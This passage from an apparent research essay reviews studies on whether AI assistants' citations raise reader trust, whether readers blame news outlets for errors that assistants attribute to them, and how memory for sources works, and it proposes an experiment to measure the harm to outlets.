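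People say they would click links much more often than Pew recorded. In the AOP's UK survey, 34% said they would click at least one link on a Google page with an AI Overview, 26% said so for ChatGPT, and 37% for AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. Pew recorded clicks in only 9% of visits, even counting both ordinary results and summary links.

The two studies took place in different countries and about a year apart, but the difference between what people say they would do and what they do probably matters more. The measured rate of checking also depends on whether one counts people or answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Some received answers with one or five numbered citations, and could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number. Of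 those who received citations, 42% looked at one or more addresses, but they did so for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%.

Seeing a web address is also a very weak check. It might show readers that an answer cites an unrelated site, but not that an answer citing the right article has changed a word. None of these figures measures how many people open the page and compare the wording.

### Whether a citation makes the answer more believable

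A trusted outlet's name is an *acceptance cue*, meaning information that makes a message more believable. Relying on it is usually sensible. A reader who has found the BBC accurate for years can believe its report about bird flu without checking it, because BBC journalists presumably have. When an assistant invents a claim and attributes it to the BBC, no BBC journalist has checked it, but the reader sees the same name and has the same reason to believe it.

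The AOP survey fits this account. Trust in the answer was about 10% when the source was completely distrusted, about 25% when it was neutral, and above 90% when it was completely trusted. Reeves, writing for the trade body, concludes that citing premium publishers makes the whole AI interface seem more reliable.

Some people's general readiness to trust could produce part of this correlation, and so could survey habits. A respondent who picks the middle of the scale for the source may well pick the middle for the answer too, which doesn't count as trust. That might explain why trust was as low as 25% for neutral sources. To measure the effect of the name itself, researchers would have to give people identical answers and randomly assign the outlet named on each.

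Two experiments have come close to this by randomising whether an answer has citations at all. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults the answers that Google's AI had given to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable references and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. References had a small but real effect, raising the average rating by 0.09 points.

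Li and Aral also replaced one reference in some of the answers with a bad one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, a difference that chance could explain, and they concluded that references raise trust whether or not they are valid. The evidence for this is fairly good for broken links, which they used in five of the seven altered answers. The other two had a working link to an irrelevant page, which is closer to misattribution. The estimate for those two is so imprecise that trust could have fallen by more than the references had added.

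Google's original answers included two errors that would have made a better test. One answer said a tetanus booster every ten years was recommended for people aged 19 to 26, but the page it cited recommended it for a much wider age range. Another, on how governments fight inflation, advised more public spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about fighting *deflation*. Li and Aral excluded both because they had no accurate version to compare them with. That was reasonable, but it removed the kind of error that matters most to a news outlet, in which the link works but the answer misreports the page.

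Ding and colleagues found that citations raised readers' trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, but that trust was 0.27 points lower when the researchers took the citations at random from other people's questions than when the citations were relevant. This is weak evidence that readers can tell good citations from bad ones, because both kinds looked the same until someone moved the mouse over them, which happened for about one answer in ten. To lower the average by 0.27 on their own, the readers who did so would have had to mark the answers down by nearly three points. They gave answers with random citations an average of 7.55, about half a point below the average for all answers with citations.

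Much of the apparent penalty is therefore probably a chance difference between the groups. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes such differences look more certain than they are. The same problem affects the 0.39-point benefit of citations, though Li and Aral's larger experiment also found an effect in that direction.

If the benefit is real, most of it came from the citation number alone. Participants usually hadn't seen which site the number stood for, so they can't have been relying on the site's reputation. An assistant may gain credibility just by appearing to have done research.

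Neither experiment varied which outlet the answer cited, and both took place in March and early April 2024, when AI search was new to many people. Their results are compatible with the AOP survey, because a trusted outlet's name could raise trust much more than a citation number does. But the survey found a gap of more than 65 percentage points between completely trusted and neutral sources. If the presence of citations changes trust so little, the outlet's name would need a remarkably large effect to produce that gap by itself.

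### The risk of a prominent citation

ChatGPT once cited the BBC for a false statement that poultry in Shropshire had to be kept indoors. Suppose it had written "according to the BBC" in large type, with a link. A careful reader could have opened the article and found that the statement wasn't there. But a poultry keeper in a hurry might have trusted it and shut the hens in, and a local vet who knew the rules might have concluded that the BBC had made a mistake. If ChatGPT had shown only a citation number instead of the BBC's name, the careful reader would have found it harder to check, but the vet would probably have blamed ChatGPT.

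The balance between these readers depends on how many of them check. If 1,000 people see the answer, 40% register the BBC's name and 1% open the article, then 400 people connect the claim with the BBC and ten can find out that the BBC never made it. The 40% is an assumption, roughly in line with the Reuters Institute's figure for search, but it would have to be very wrong for the first group not to be much larger than the second. Some readers will spot the error without opening the article. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. Since so few people open the links, many of them are presumably comparing the answer with what they already know, as the vet did. They can recognise that a claim is false without learning that the outlet didn't publish it.

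Providing more citations might increase checking. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 59 of the 101 people who received five citations looked at at least one address, compared with 24 of the 96 who received a single citation. Trust was barely higher with five citations than with one. Adding citations looks like an easy improvement, although readers are also more likely to move the mouse over one of five numerals in a row by accident.

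However, paying more attention doesn't guarantee that people catch mistakes. Li and Aral's participants spent about six seconds longer on answers with references and made roughly one extra click for every three answers. They were most attentive on the first question, but those whose first answer contained a bad reference trusted it about as much as the others trusted theirs. Highlighting doubtful statements in colour lowered trust by 0.16 points, but people who saw the highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each answer. They seem to have relied on the colours instead of checking the answers themselves.

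Publishers usually ask for more prominent credit because it promotes their brands and may bring them visitors. They would be safer if they also asked for the supporting passage to appear beside the claim. Software would have to copy the passage directly from the article, because assistants sometimes alter quotations. A reader could then compare the claim with the passage without leaving the page, and the vet would see at once that the BBC had written something else.

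## Measuring whether readers blame the outlet

A reader who spots a false claim under the BBC's name, as the vet did, still has to decide whose mistake it was. The best-known figures on this come from a poll of 2,000 UK adults that Ipsos ran for the BBC, which published it in October 2025. Ponsford reports that 35% "instinctively" agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. On who should deal with such errors, 36% said AI providers should ensure accurate answers, 31% said the government or regulators should set and enforce rules, and 23% said news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when an AI summary caused the error. People in every age group held the cited source at least partly responsible, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

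The BBC concluded that these errors can make people less confident in the cited outlet as well as in the assistant. That is plausible, but people's opinions about who is responsible for the errors can't establish that their confidence falls.

### Holding an outlet responsible and trusting it less

Blaming the BBC is different from trusting it less. Someone in the 23% might think the BBC should keep a closer eye on how phones display its alerts, but believe its bulletins as much as before. Someone else might say Apple was entirely at fault for the Mangione alert and still hesitate the next time "BBC News" appears on the lock screen. The survey would count only the first person as blaming the BBC, even though the second is the one who trusts it less. Legal liability is also separate, since a court can find an AI company liable whatever readers think of the outlet.

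The answers also depend heavily on the wording. With 2,000 respondents, chance would shift the 35% by only about two points either way, so the gap between 23% and 35% must come mostly from the questions. People tend to agree with statements in polls, which would push up the 35%. The 23% seems to come from a question that had respondents choose between several answers, because the three shares add up to 90%.

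In April and May 2025, Ipsos asked a different group of 2,000 UK adults about AI in the media. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* reports that 63% looked to government and independent regulators for governance, twice the 31% in the other survey. It adds that people "still hold media brands directly responsible". That research was mainly about media companies' own use of AI, such as cloned presenters' voices and AI-written news, so it would be a mistake to combine the two sets of figures.

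Respondents in the BBC's survey also knew from the questions that AI had produced the error, which readers often don't know. In the AOP's survey, according to Reeves, 37% of people did not realise that AI tools can fabricate information or sources, and the figure was around 45% among those aged 45 to 54. A reader who doesn't know that an assistant can make things up has little reason to suspect it and may blame the outlet instead. The share who blame the outlet could therefore be well above 35% among readers who notice an error but don't know its cause.

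Even then, the 35% would apply only to people who register the outlet's name and recognise that the claim is false, which is a fairly small group. Of 1,000 people who see a false claim credited to the BBC, perhaps 400 register the BBC's name. If one in ten of those recognises that the claim is false, and 35% of them blame the BBC, that makes 14 people. The one in ten is a guess, and it would be far too low for a glaring falsehood. But quoting the 35% as the share of an assistant's users who will turn against an outlet ignores both conditions.

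### Reasons to expect readers to blame the outlet

People who use chatbots for news seem to judge an answer partly by the sources it cites. For *Action, Ease & Personalization*, Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed 53 people in October 2025 for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation. According to CNTI's *About This Study*, 27 were in the US and 26 in India. All used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. They shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. The interviewees largely transferred their opinion of a source to the chatbot's answer, whether or not it reported the source faithfully. One American saw no need to check the links because "you can always double check if you want to".

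In these cases the outlet's reputation affects how people see the answer. The answer's faults would be more likely to affect how people see the outlet if they regarded the assistant as a neutral go-between, as many of the Indian interviewees did. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* quotes one who called chatbots "nothing but a library". Someone who finds a mistake in a library book blames the author, not the librarian. Other interviewees worried that chatbots had biases, and one called them a "black box". People who already suspect the assistant should be readier to blame it for errors.

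The interviewees were also more patient with chatbots than with journalists. Many had a low opinion of news media other than the outlets they preferred, citing bias, commercial interests and sensationalism. When a chatbot gave a wrong answer, the same people corrected it and tried again. CNTI suggests that because people can reply to a chatbot, they give it second chances that they don't give a fixed text. If a reader already distrusts an outlet, they could therefore judge it more harshly than the assistant that misquoted it.

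Three interviewees, however, responded to outdated results by writing a more specific prompt, which suggests they blamed the chatbot, or their own question, more than the publishers of the old articles. One had asked for a college football schedule and received the previous year's. Another noticed that all the articles a chatbot had linked to dated from early 2024, and the third was frustrated to get month-old articles about a fast-moving story. As Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues acknowledge, the interviews can't show how common either reaction is.

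Industrial accidents give another reason to expect readers to blame the outlet. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, responsibility tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, misled by other readings, shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident mainly to human error. Elish compares the operators to the crumple zone that absorbs the force of a car crash, because they took the blame and so protected the technology's reputation.

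A cited outlet has even less control than those operators, and readers see its name. But the operators made mistakes that worsened the accident, while the BBC's only contribution to Apple's headline was a correct story. Elish's evidence also consists of case histories, press coverage and official reports, which can't show how many members of the public blamed the operators.

### Reasons to expect readers to blame the assistant

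Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, used Elish's term for the opposite result, in which a machine absorbs blame that would otherwise go to a person. Participants exchanged messages with a stranger who secretly worked for the researchers and made sure the pair either reached agreement or failed to. Some participants used an ordinary messaging app, and others used Google Allo, which suggested replies they could send with one tap.

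When a conversation failed, people using Allo, a messaging app with AI-suggested replies, gave the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have given their partner. They treated the AI as having a will of its own only when the conversation went wrong. The suggested replies also increased trust between partners. If readers treat assistants the same way, an outlet is better off when readers can see that an AI was involved.

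However, the experiment was very different from reading news, because failing to agree with a stranger is not like being told something false. The sample was also small. Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication* reports 113 students, fewer than 30 for each combination of app and outcome.

Some evidence also suggests that people draw weaker conclusions about a sender when they know that AI helped write the message. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues gave 399 people imaginary scenarios across two studies. Participants saw messages with an AI label as less revealing of the sender's moral character. By the same logic, a reader who knows that an assistant wrote a sentence should learn very little about the BBC from it.

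Elish's argument and Hohenstein and Jung's result may both be right, because people can only blame a machine if they notice it. Allo's suggestions were on the screen throughout the conversation. At Three Mile Island, the public heard that operators had turned off the pumps, while the poor design of the control room took longer to explain. Apple's alert was more like Three Mile Island, because it displayed the BBC's name prominently and only a small icon showed that software had rewritten the headline. Chatbot users, however, know they are asking a machine. If this explanation is correct, outlets should get more blame for errors in notifications than for equally bad errors in chatbot answers.

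### What readers learn from a source's mistakes

An outlet could also lose trust without anyone blaming it, if readers keep a rough count of how often it is right. Krogulska, Izdebska and colleagues (2023), in *Whom to trust?*, tested how well people do this. In each of three experiments, 72 people in Poland judged whether trivia statements were true or false, with hints from two sources who were supposedly previous participants. One source was right 83% of the time and the other 50%. Participants had to work out from their own knowledge which source was more accurate.

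In the first experiment, participants began with 48 easy questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, which gave them a chance to notice the worse source's obvious mistakes. They then answered 288 hard questions, two-thirds of them with hints. At the end, 47 participants said the better source had been more accurate, and 24 said the worse one had. But on the hard questions, participants had followed both sources about equally.

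In the second experiment, participants studied the correct answers immediately before the test. This time 29 named the better source, six named the worse, and 37 chose neither. Participants also followed the better source more closely. In the third, a day passed between studying and the test. There were still more people who named the better source than the worse (28 to 11), but the difference in how closely participants followed the two was again small enough to be due to chance.

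People can therefore recognise that one source is less reliable than another and still rely on both equally, which is a good reason to measure what readers do as well as whom they blame. The results also suggest that people are slow to judge a source by its ordinary mistakes. After 96 hints from each source, about half the participants in the last two experiments didn't name either source as more accurate, and a reader who sees one false statement about poultry in Shropshire has far less evidence than they had.

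A glaring error may lower trust faster. Krogulska and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Collins and others, in which people who had just read an implausible statement from a source found its next, neutral statement less plausible too. So a single implausible message can lower trust in the next one, at least when people know little else about the source.

Readers usually already know something about a major news outlet. Suppose a woman remembers 100 BBC reports, two of which were wrong. If she mistakes an assistant's error for the BBC's, her estimate of its error rate rises from 2% to about 3%. If the assistant instead names a local newspaper she has read only twice and found no mistakes in, her estimate rises from zero to one in three. If readers reason even roughly like this, misattribution should do the most harm to outlets they hardly know. Regular readers should be the most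 forgiving, and some chatbot users are regular readers. Columbia Journalism Review reports that participants in one study used chatbots to get their bearings on a topic but still relied on authoritative outlets for deeper research and high-stakes stories.

### Experiments with AI labels

To find out whether an error lowers trust, researchers have to randomize which readers see it. The closest experiments instead randomize which readers see a label saying that AI helped produce a news article.

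In an early study, *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon (2023) gave each of 1,483 people in the US an AI-generated article about the film *Barbie*, a BRICS summit or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. Some articles carried a label disclosing the use of AI. On average, readers found the labelled articles less trustworthy, but not less accurate or fair. The drop in trust came mostly from people who already trusted the news more and knew more about how journalism works. Listing the article's sources largely cancelled out the drop.

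These results show that trust can fall without any change in how accurate people think an article is, so a study of misattribution that measures only perceived accuracy could miss the loss. The readers who reacted most were also those whose trust an outlet has most reason to protect.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports the largest experiment here, which used a random sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Participants were shown an article about universal basic income on a page that resembled BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with a round icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

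The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made people slightly less interested in learning more about basic income, but it had no detectable effect on their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation in online news. An increase in that concern of more than about 0.07 points on the five-point scale is unlikely, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that every sign of AI makes people suspicious of all online news. Wang and colleagues did not ask about trust in the BBC, whose page they had imitated, so the label's effect on that trust is unknown.

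Wang and colleagues also gave half the participants a short explanation of generative AI beforehand. They expected it to make the label more damaging, but it removed most of the label's effect on perceived accuracy. They suggest that the explanation may have made AI seem more normal. If so, the label's effect may have shrunk since 2024 as people have got used to these tools.

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, measured trust in an outlet separately from trust in its articles. Forty people each read 12 short articles, in three sessions. After every article, they rated how fair, unbiased and accurate it was. At the end of each session, they rated the fictional outlet that had supposedly published the articles and said whether they would subscribe to it.

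Average trust in the outlet was 9.91 out of 15 when the articles had no AI disclosure, 10.31 with a one-line disclosure and 9.89 with a detailed one. The proportion of readers willing to subscribe was 50%, 44% and 28%, respectively. Trust was almost the same with the detailed disclosure as with none, but far fewer people were willing to subscribe, so a trust questionnaire may not measure everything that matters to a publisher. However, fewer than 20 people saw each kind of disclosure, and the overall drop in willingness to subscribe narrowly missed statistical significance. Everyone read the articles without a disclosure first, so boredom may explain part of the difference.

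All three experiments concern news that the publisher itself appeared to have produced with AI. A reader who thinks less of a newspaper for publishing machine-written articles is objecting to its own decision. When ChatGPT changes a quotation from that newspaper, the editors have no part in the change, and a fair-minded reader who knows this has no reason to think less of them. The experiments also varied what people knew about an article's origin, but did not include a falsehood for them to discover. A field experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* addressed a different problem, the difficulty of telling AI-generated content from authentic content.

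### Designing the missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an assistant's error lowers trust in the outlet it names. It would not be hard to design. Researchers would choose a real news story and randomly assign each participant one of four versions:

- an accurate AI summary that names the outlet
- a distorted summary that names the outlet
- the same distorted summary without the outlet's name
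- the same false claim in what looks like the outlet's own article

Some of those who read a false version would learn nothing more before answering the questions. Others would learn that the claim was false, and others still would also learn who had introduced the error. That makes nine groups with a false version and one with the accurate summary. The main comparisons would be these:

| Groups to compare | What the difference in trust measures |
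|---|---|
| Distorted and accurate summaries, both naming the outlet | The cost to the outlet of the assistant's error |
| Distorted summaries with and without the outlet's name | How much of that cost comes from the name |
| Distorted summary and the outlet's own false article | Whether readers treat the assistant's error as the outlet's |
| Distorted summary, with and without an explanation of the cause | Whether knowing who made the error protects the outlet |

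The version of the summary that doesn't name the outlet is important because learning about any false claim might make people warier of all news. If trust in the BBC falls by the same amount whether or not the summary mentioned it, naming the BBC did not cause the drop. The effect of the assistant's mistake can then be compared with the effect of a false article by the outlet itself. If that article lowered trust by 0.3 standard deviations and the assistant's distortion lowered it by 0.1, the outlet would lose a third as much trust for the assistant's mistake as for its own.

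Participants should rate their trust in the outlet before anyone asks them about blame, because asking whether the BBC is responsible suggests that it might be. They should also rate a rival outlet, news in general and the assistant, because trust in each can change separately. Having participants choose between articles from several outlets would add a measure of behaviour, which seems worthwhile given the results on subscriptions and trivia hints.

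The study should use real outlets, because a fictional outlet has no reputation to lose. Ideally, it would include a famous outlet and a little-known one, and several stories with errors ranging from subtle, such as replacing "preparation" with "experience", to blatant, such as the Mangione headline. Researchers should tell every participant before they leave which claims were false and that the outlet never published them.

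The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. If d is 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. If d is 0.2, about 390 per group are enough.

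A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is small, enough to move someone from the middle of the public's ranking of trust in the BBC to about the 46th percentile. But a larger average effect seems unlikely, because many participants won't register the outlet's name. If 40% do, and their trust falls by 0.25 standard deviations, average trust across all participants falls by only 0.1.

The analysis should include participants who missed the outlet's name. Prajod and colleagues excluded six of their 40 participants for missing or not reading a disclosure, even though the instructions had told everyone to read it. In this experiment, exclusion would inflate the estimate of harm, since the harm may be limited partly because some readers don't notice the outlet. It could also make the groups less comparable, since people who notice a name on a false claim may differ from those who notice it on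 a true one.

Ten groups of 1,570 would require 15,700 people, about four times as many as Wang and colleagues had. A sample like theirs, with 1,898 people in the labelled group and 1,963 in the unlabelled group, would be enough for one of the comparisons in the table. Researchers can reduce the number of people needed by asking participants a week or two beforehand how much they trust several outlets. Most people's trust changes little in that time, so adjusting for the earlier answers removes much of the variation unrelated to the experiment. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the number needed falls by about half, to roughly 800 per group.

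An outlet that can afford only one comparison should probably choose the last one in the table. If trust recovers once readers learn that the assistant introduced the error, the outlet has good reason to publicise the cause as well as the correct facts. If trust stays down even among readers who know the outlet did nothing wrong, then association with the error is enough to lower trust, and the outlet might be safer keeping its name out of such answers.

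## Testing what readers remember and whom they credit

Suppose the poultry keeper believes ChatGPT's false statement about Shropshire, which it credited to the BBC, and repeats it to a neighbour a week later. If he asks where she heard it, she might name the BBC or ChatGPT, or say she can't remember. Her answer will largely determine whom he blames if he knows the statement is false, and may determine whether he believes her if he doesn't.

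### How people work out where they learned something

*Source monitoring* is the mental process of deciding where remembered information came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that most later research uses. On this account, people infer a memory's source from whatever else they remember, such as what they saw and heard, where they were and what they were thinking, because memories have no labels showing their origin. For example, according to *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may decide that it came from the radio rather than television.

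A reader who opened a BBC article may later remember the photograph at the top or the page layout. An assistant presents material from the BBC, *The Telegraph* and Wikipedia in the same typeface and much the same style, so someone who reads only the answer has little besides the names to tell the outlets apart.

When people can't remember such details, they fall back on what seems plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* points out that they may decide they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. This works well when sources publish what people expect, but an assistant's errors are often plausible too, such as an order to keep hens indoors, which is the sort of thing the BBC would report.

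Expectations seem to change people's guesses more than their memories. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* reviews evidence for this and adds that people who have forgotten a source tend to guess in proportion to how often they encountered each one. If an assistant usually cites the BBC, users who forget the source of a claim may credit the BBC even when the assistant cited Sky News. The risk would differ between assistants because some cite the BBC far more often than others.

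A 1998 experiment by Law, described in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues, 2020), shows why it matters whether people remember the source. Law showed people short marketing claims, such as one about British Airways' passenger numbers. Some claims came from a trustworthy source, such as a consumer report, and others from an untrustworthy one, such as a television commercial. Fifteen minutes later, participants rated the truth of the same claims, now without sources and mixed with new ones. They rated claims from trustworthy sources as truer than claims from untrustworthy ones only if they still remembered the source. When they had forgotten it, they rated even claims from untrustworthy sources as truer than new claims.

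### Separating memory from guessing

Like the recall test for outlets' names, a source-monitoring test has to allow for guessing. *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* describes the usual version of the test. Participants study statements from different sources and later see them again, mixed with new ones. For each statement, they say whether they saw it before and, if so, where it came from. To study misattribution, a researcher could take half the statements from an outlet's articles and half from an assistant's answers, and test people a week later.

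Five probabilities determine the responses:

- D is the chance that a person recognises a statement they have seen.
- d is the chance that they then recall its source.
- a is the chance that they guess "outlet" for a statement they recognise but whose source they have forgotten.
- b is the chance that they guess "seen before" for a statement they don't recognise.
- g is the chance that they then guess "outlet".

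A reader can wrongly credit the outlet with an assistant's claim in two ways. They may recognise the claim, forget its source and guess the outlet, or they may fail to recognise it, guess that they have seen it anyway, and then guess the outlet. Adding the two gives

probability of crediting the outlet = D(1 − d)a + (1 − D)bg

Suppose, using invented values, that D is 0.7, d is 0.3, a is 0.7, b is 0.3 and g is 0.7. The first part is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343, and the second is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.063. People would then credit the outlet with about 41% of the assistant's claims. If they recalled the source twice as often, with d at 0.6, the figure would fall to about 26%.

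A researcher starts with the responses and works back to the probabilities. With the first set of values, the responses would look like this:

| Where the statement came from | "Outlet" | "Assistant" | "Not seen before" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outlet | 62% | 17% | 21% |
| The assistant | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Neither (new statement) | 21% | 9% | 70% |

Participants credit the outlet with 62% of its own statements, but also with 21% of statements they have never seen. They must be guessing a lot, so the 62% probably overstates how well they remember.

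The new statements show how people guess. Participants say they have seen 30% of them, so b is 0.3, and they credit the outlet with 70% of those, so g is 0.7. They say they have seen 79% of the old statements, and correcting this for guessing gives D = (0.79 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 0.7. Guessing adds the same amount to the outlet's share in the first two rows, so subtracting 41% from 62% removes it. The remaining 21% is D × d, the share of statements that people recognised and whose source they remembered, so d is 0.21 / 0.7, or 0.3. The formula then gives a.

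This calculation assumes that people remember the outlet's statements and the assistant's equally well. More complex models, such as Bayen and colleagues' two-high-threshold model, also allow for people being certain that a statement is new.

Readers' assumptions can matter as much as their memories. If d stays at 0.3 but people guess "outlet" 30% of the time (a and g are both 0.3), they credit the outlet with just 17% of the assistant's claims. Readers with poor memories who assume that everything came from ChatGPT could therefore do an outlet less harm than readers with better memories who assume that all news comes from the BBC.

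### How well people remember that AI was involved

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, used a model of this kind to test memory for work done with a chatbot. Their 184 participants in the UK and the US each came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, half of them with a chatbot's help. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot for half. A week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had worded it alone or with AI.

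The model's estimates suggest that participants recognised 86% of their material. When they recognised an item, they recalled the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the wording 62% of the time. The invented values of 0.3 and 0.6 for d are not far from these estimates. When participants had to guess, they said "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for wording, as if they assumed that the ideas were their own and the neat sentences were the chatbot's. Readers who think about news the same way might guess that the facts came from journalists and only the phrasing from the assistant.

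People had the most trouble when the idea and the sentence had different origins. They identified the source of an idea correctly about 92% of the time when they had done everything themselves, but only 38% of the time, worse than a coin toss, when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. They seem to have inferred that the idea was theirs because they had written the sentence. They also had little sense of their mistakes, with confidence averaging 80 out of 100 for these ideas and 85 for those that involved no AI.

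The task differed importantly from reading news, because participants had to decide whether something came from themselves or a chatbot, rather than from a chatbot or a newspaper. They had also worked on each item, while a reader may only glance at an answer. But an assistant's summary of a BBC report is a similar mixture, with reporting from the BBC and wording from the assistant. People who merge the two could credit everything to the BBC or everything to the assistant.

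### Whether the assistant drops out of the story

When ChatGPT cites the BBC for a claim, a reader with an accurate memory will recall that ChatGPT said the BBC reported it. This requires remembering the claim, both sources and which one cited the other. A reader might plausibly remember only that the BBC reported it, and would then have only the BBC to blame if the claim turned out to be false.

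The source monitoring framework gives some support to this prediction. The outlet's name may be part of the sentence the reader is trying to remember, while the assistant's name usually appears elsewhere on the screen, if at all. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day has read hundreds of its answers, so remembering that they were using ChatGPT does little to help them recall one particular claim. If they have to guess where a news story came from, a news organisation is a plausible guess.

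However, the Reuters Institute's 2017 study found that people who came to a story through search or social media were more likely to remember the platform than the outlet. If assistants are like those platforms, people will more often remember ChatGPT than the outlet it cited, and an outlet they forget will get neither credit nor blame. Which source people forget could also depend on the product. Someone who has typed a question to a chatbot and argued with its reply has more reason to remember the assistant than someone who glanced at a summary above Google's search results.

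The closest test of the prediction comes from health communication. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026), 774 German adults each read a short nutrition text that ChatGPT had written. About half saw a note directly below the text saying so. Participants rated the text and then drafted a WhatsApp message passing the information on to a friend. The researchers waited until after this to ask whether the text had named its author.

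Of the 383 people who had seen the note, 41.5% said that the text gave a source, and 135 (35%) correctly identified the source as AI. Only 17 of the 569 people who wrote a message (3%) mentioned AI, but the 569 include people who had never seen the note. If half of them had seen it, the rate among those who had was at most about 6%. At least four of the 17 mentioned AI because they distrusted it, and two of those refused to write a proper message for that reason.

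So people can leave the assistant out within minutes, before they have had much time to forget it. Even if all 17 messages came from the 135 people who had identified the source as AI, most of that group did not mention it. They may have considered it unimportant, but in ordinary conversation the effect is the same as if they had forgotten, because the friend never learns that AI was involved.

König and colleagues' text didn't cite a news outlet, though, so their results can't show whether people would have retained an outlet's name in place of the assistant's. A direct test would have people ask an assistant a question, read an answer that names an outlet, and tell a friend about it a week later. The researchers would then ask the participants where they had read the claim and, separately, who had originally reported it. A single question that offers a choice between "the BBC" and "ChatGPT"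 would miss people who remember that ChatGPT cited the BBC. Those people still credit the BBC with the claim, but if they learn that it is false, they can also suspect that ChatGPT misreported it.

Attribution can also disappear when AI models retell a story. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models passed a news article along a chain of 100 rewrites, and people then read either the original or the final version. Readers of the original answered four factual questions with 81% accuracy, compared with 42% for readers of the final version. The article's two main figures survived fairly well, but most of the supporting detail and attribution did not. A typical AI answer is only a rewrite or two away from the article, so it should lose far less, but the detail and attribution a reader would need to trace the claim are still the most likely to be lost.

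### Repetition makes claims seem truer

A reader may forget both the assistant and the outlet and still find the claim familiar when it comes up again. People tend to judge a statement truer because they have come across it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The most common explanation is that people find a repeated statement easier to process and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Earlier experiments have found the effect even among people who knew the correct answer or had been warned about the effect.

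Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, measured how long the illusory truth effect lasts, meaning the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. They had 567 British adults read 64 obscure trivia statements, half of them false, and sort them by topic. Participants then rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true) in four sessions. Each rating session used 16 of the original statements and 16 new ones, with no statement repeated across sessions.

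| Time since first reading | Average rating, repeated | Average rating, new | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

Reading a statement once still raised belief in it slightly a month later, and 85% of participants rated the repeated statements truer on average. But the effect shrank by about four-fifths over the month, so an assistant's error should do more harm if the reader sees the same claim again that evening, perhaps in a friend's message or another AI answer, than if they see it again a month later.

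The decline that Henderson and colleagues found also counts against the theory that a statement becomes more believable as people forget where they read it, because they start to credit it to a better source. If that theory were right, the effect would grow over time. But this is a weak test for AI answers, because the trivia had no source apart from the experiment itself, which left participants with no distrusted source to forget. Persuasion researchers have separately studied messages from distrusted sources.

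Nadarevic and colleagues tested how repetition and the outlet's name affect how believable people find headlines. In one of their experiments, 64 people at the University of Mannheim read a set of headlines without sources. They then rated how believable those headlines and some new ones were, in a layout resembling Facebook's. Each headline now appeared under a well-known German or international news outlet, a made-up outlet or no outlet. A well-known name raised the average rating from 3.49 to 3.90 on a six-point scale, while a made-up name made no clear difference. Repetition raised the average from 3.48 to 3.73. The two effects added together, so people found repeated headlines from well-known outlets the most believable.

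Because the researchers assigned the names, this is much better evidence than the AOP's survey that a trusted outlet's name itself makes a claim more believable. The effect is fairly modest, at less than half a point, and may be different for AI answers, which contain much more text than a headline and often cite several outlets at once.

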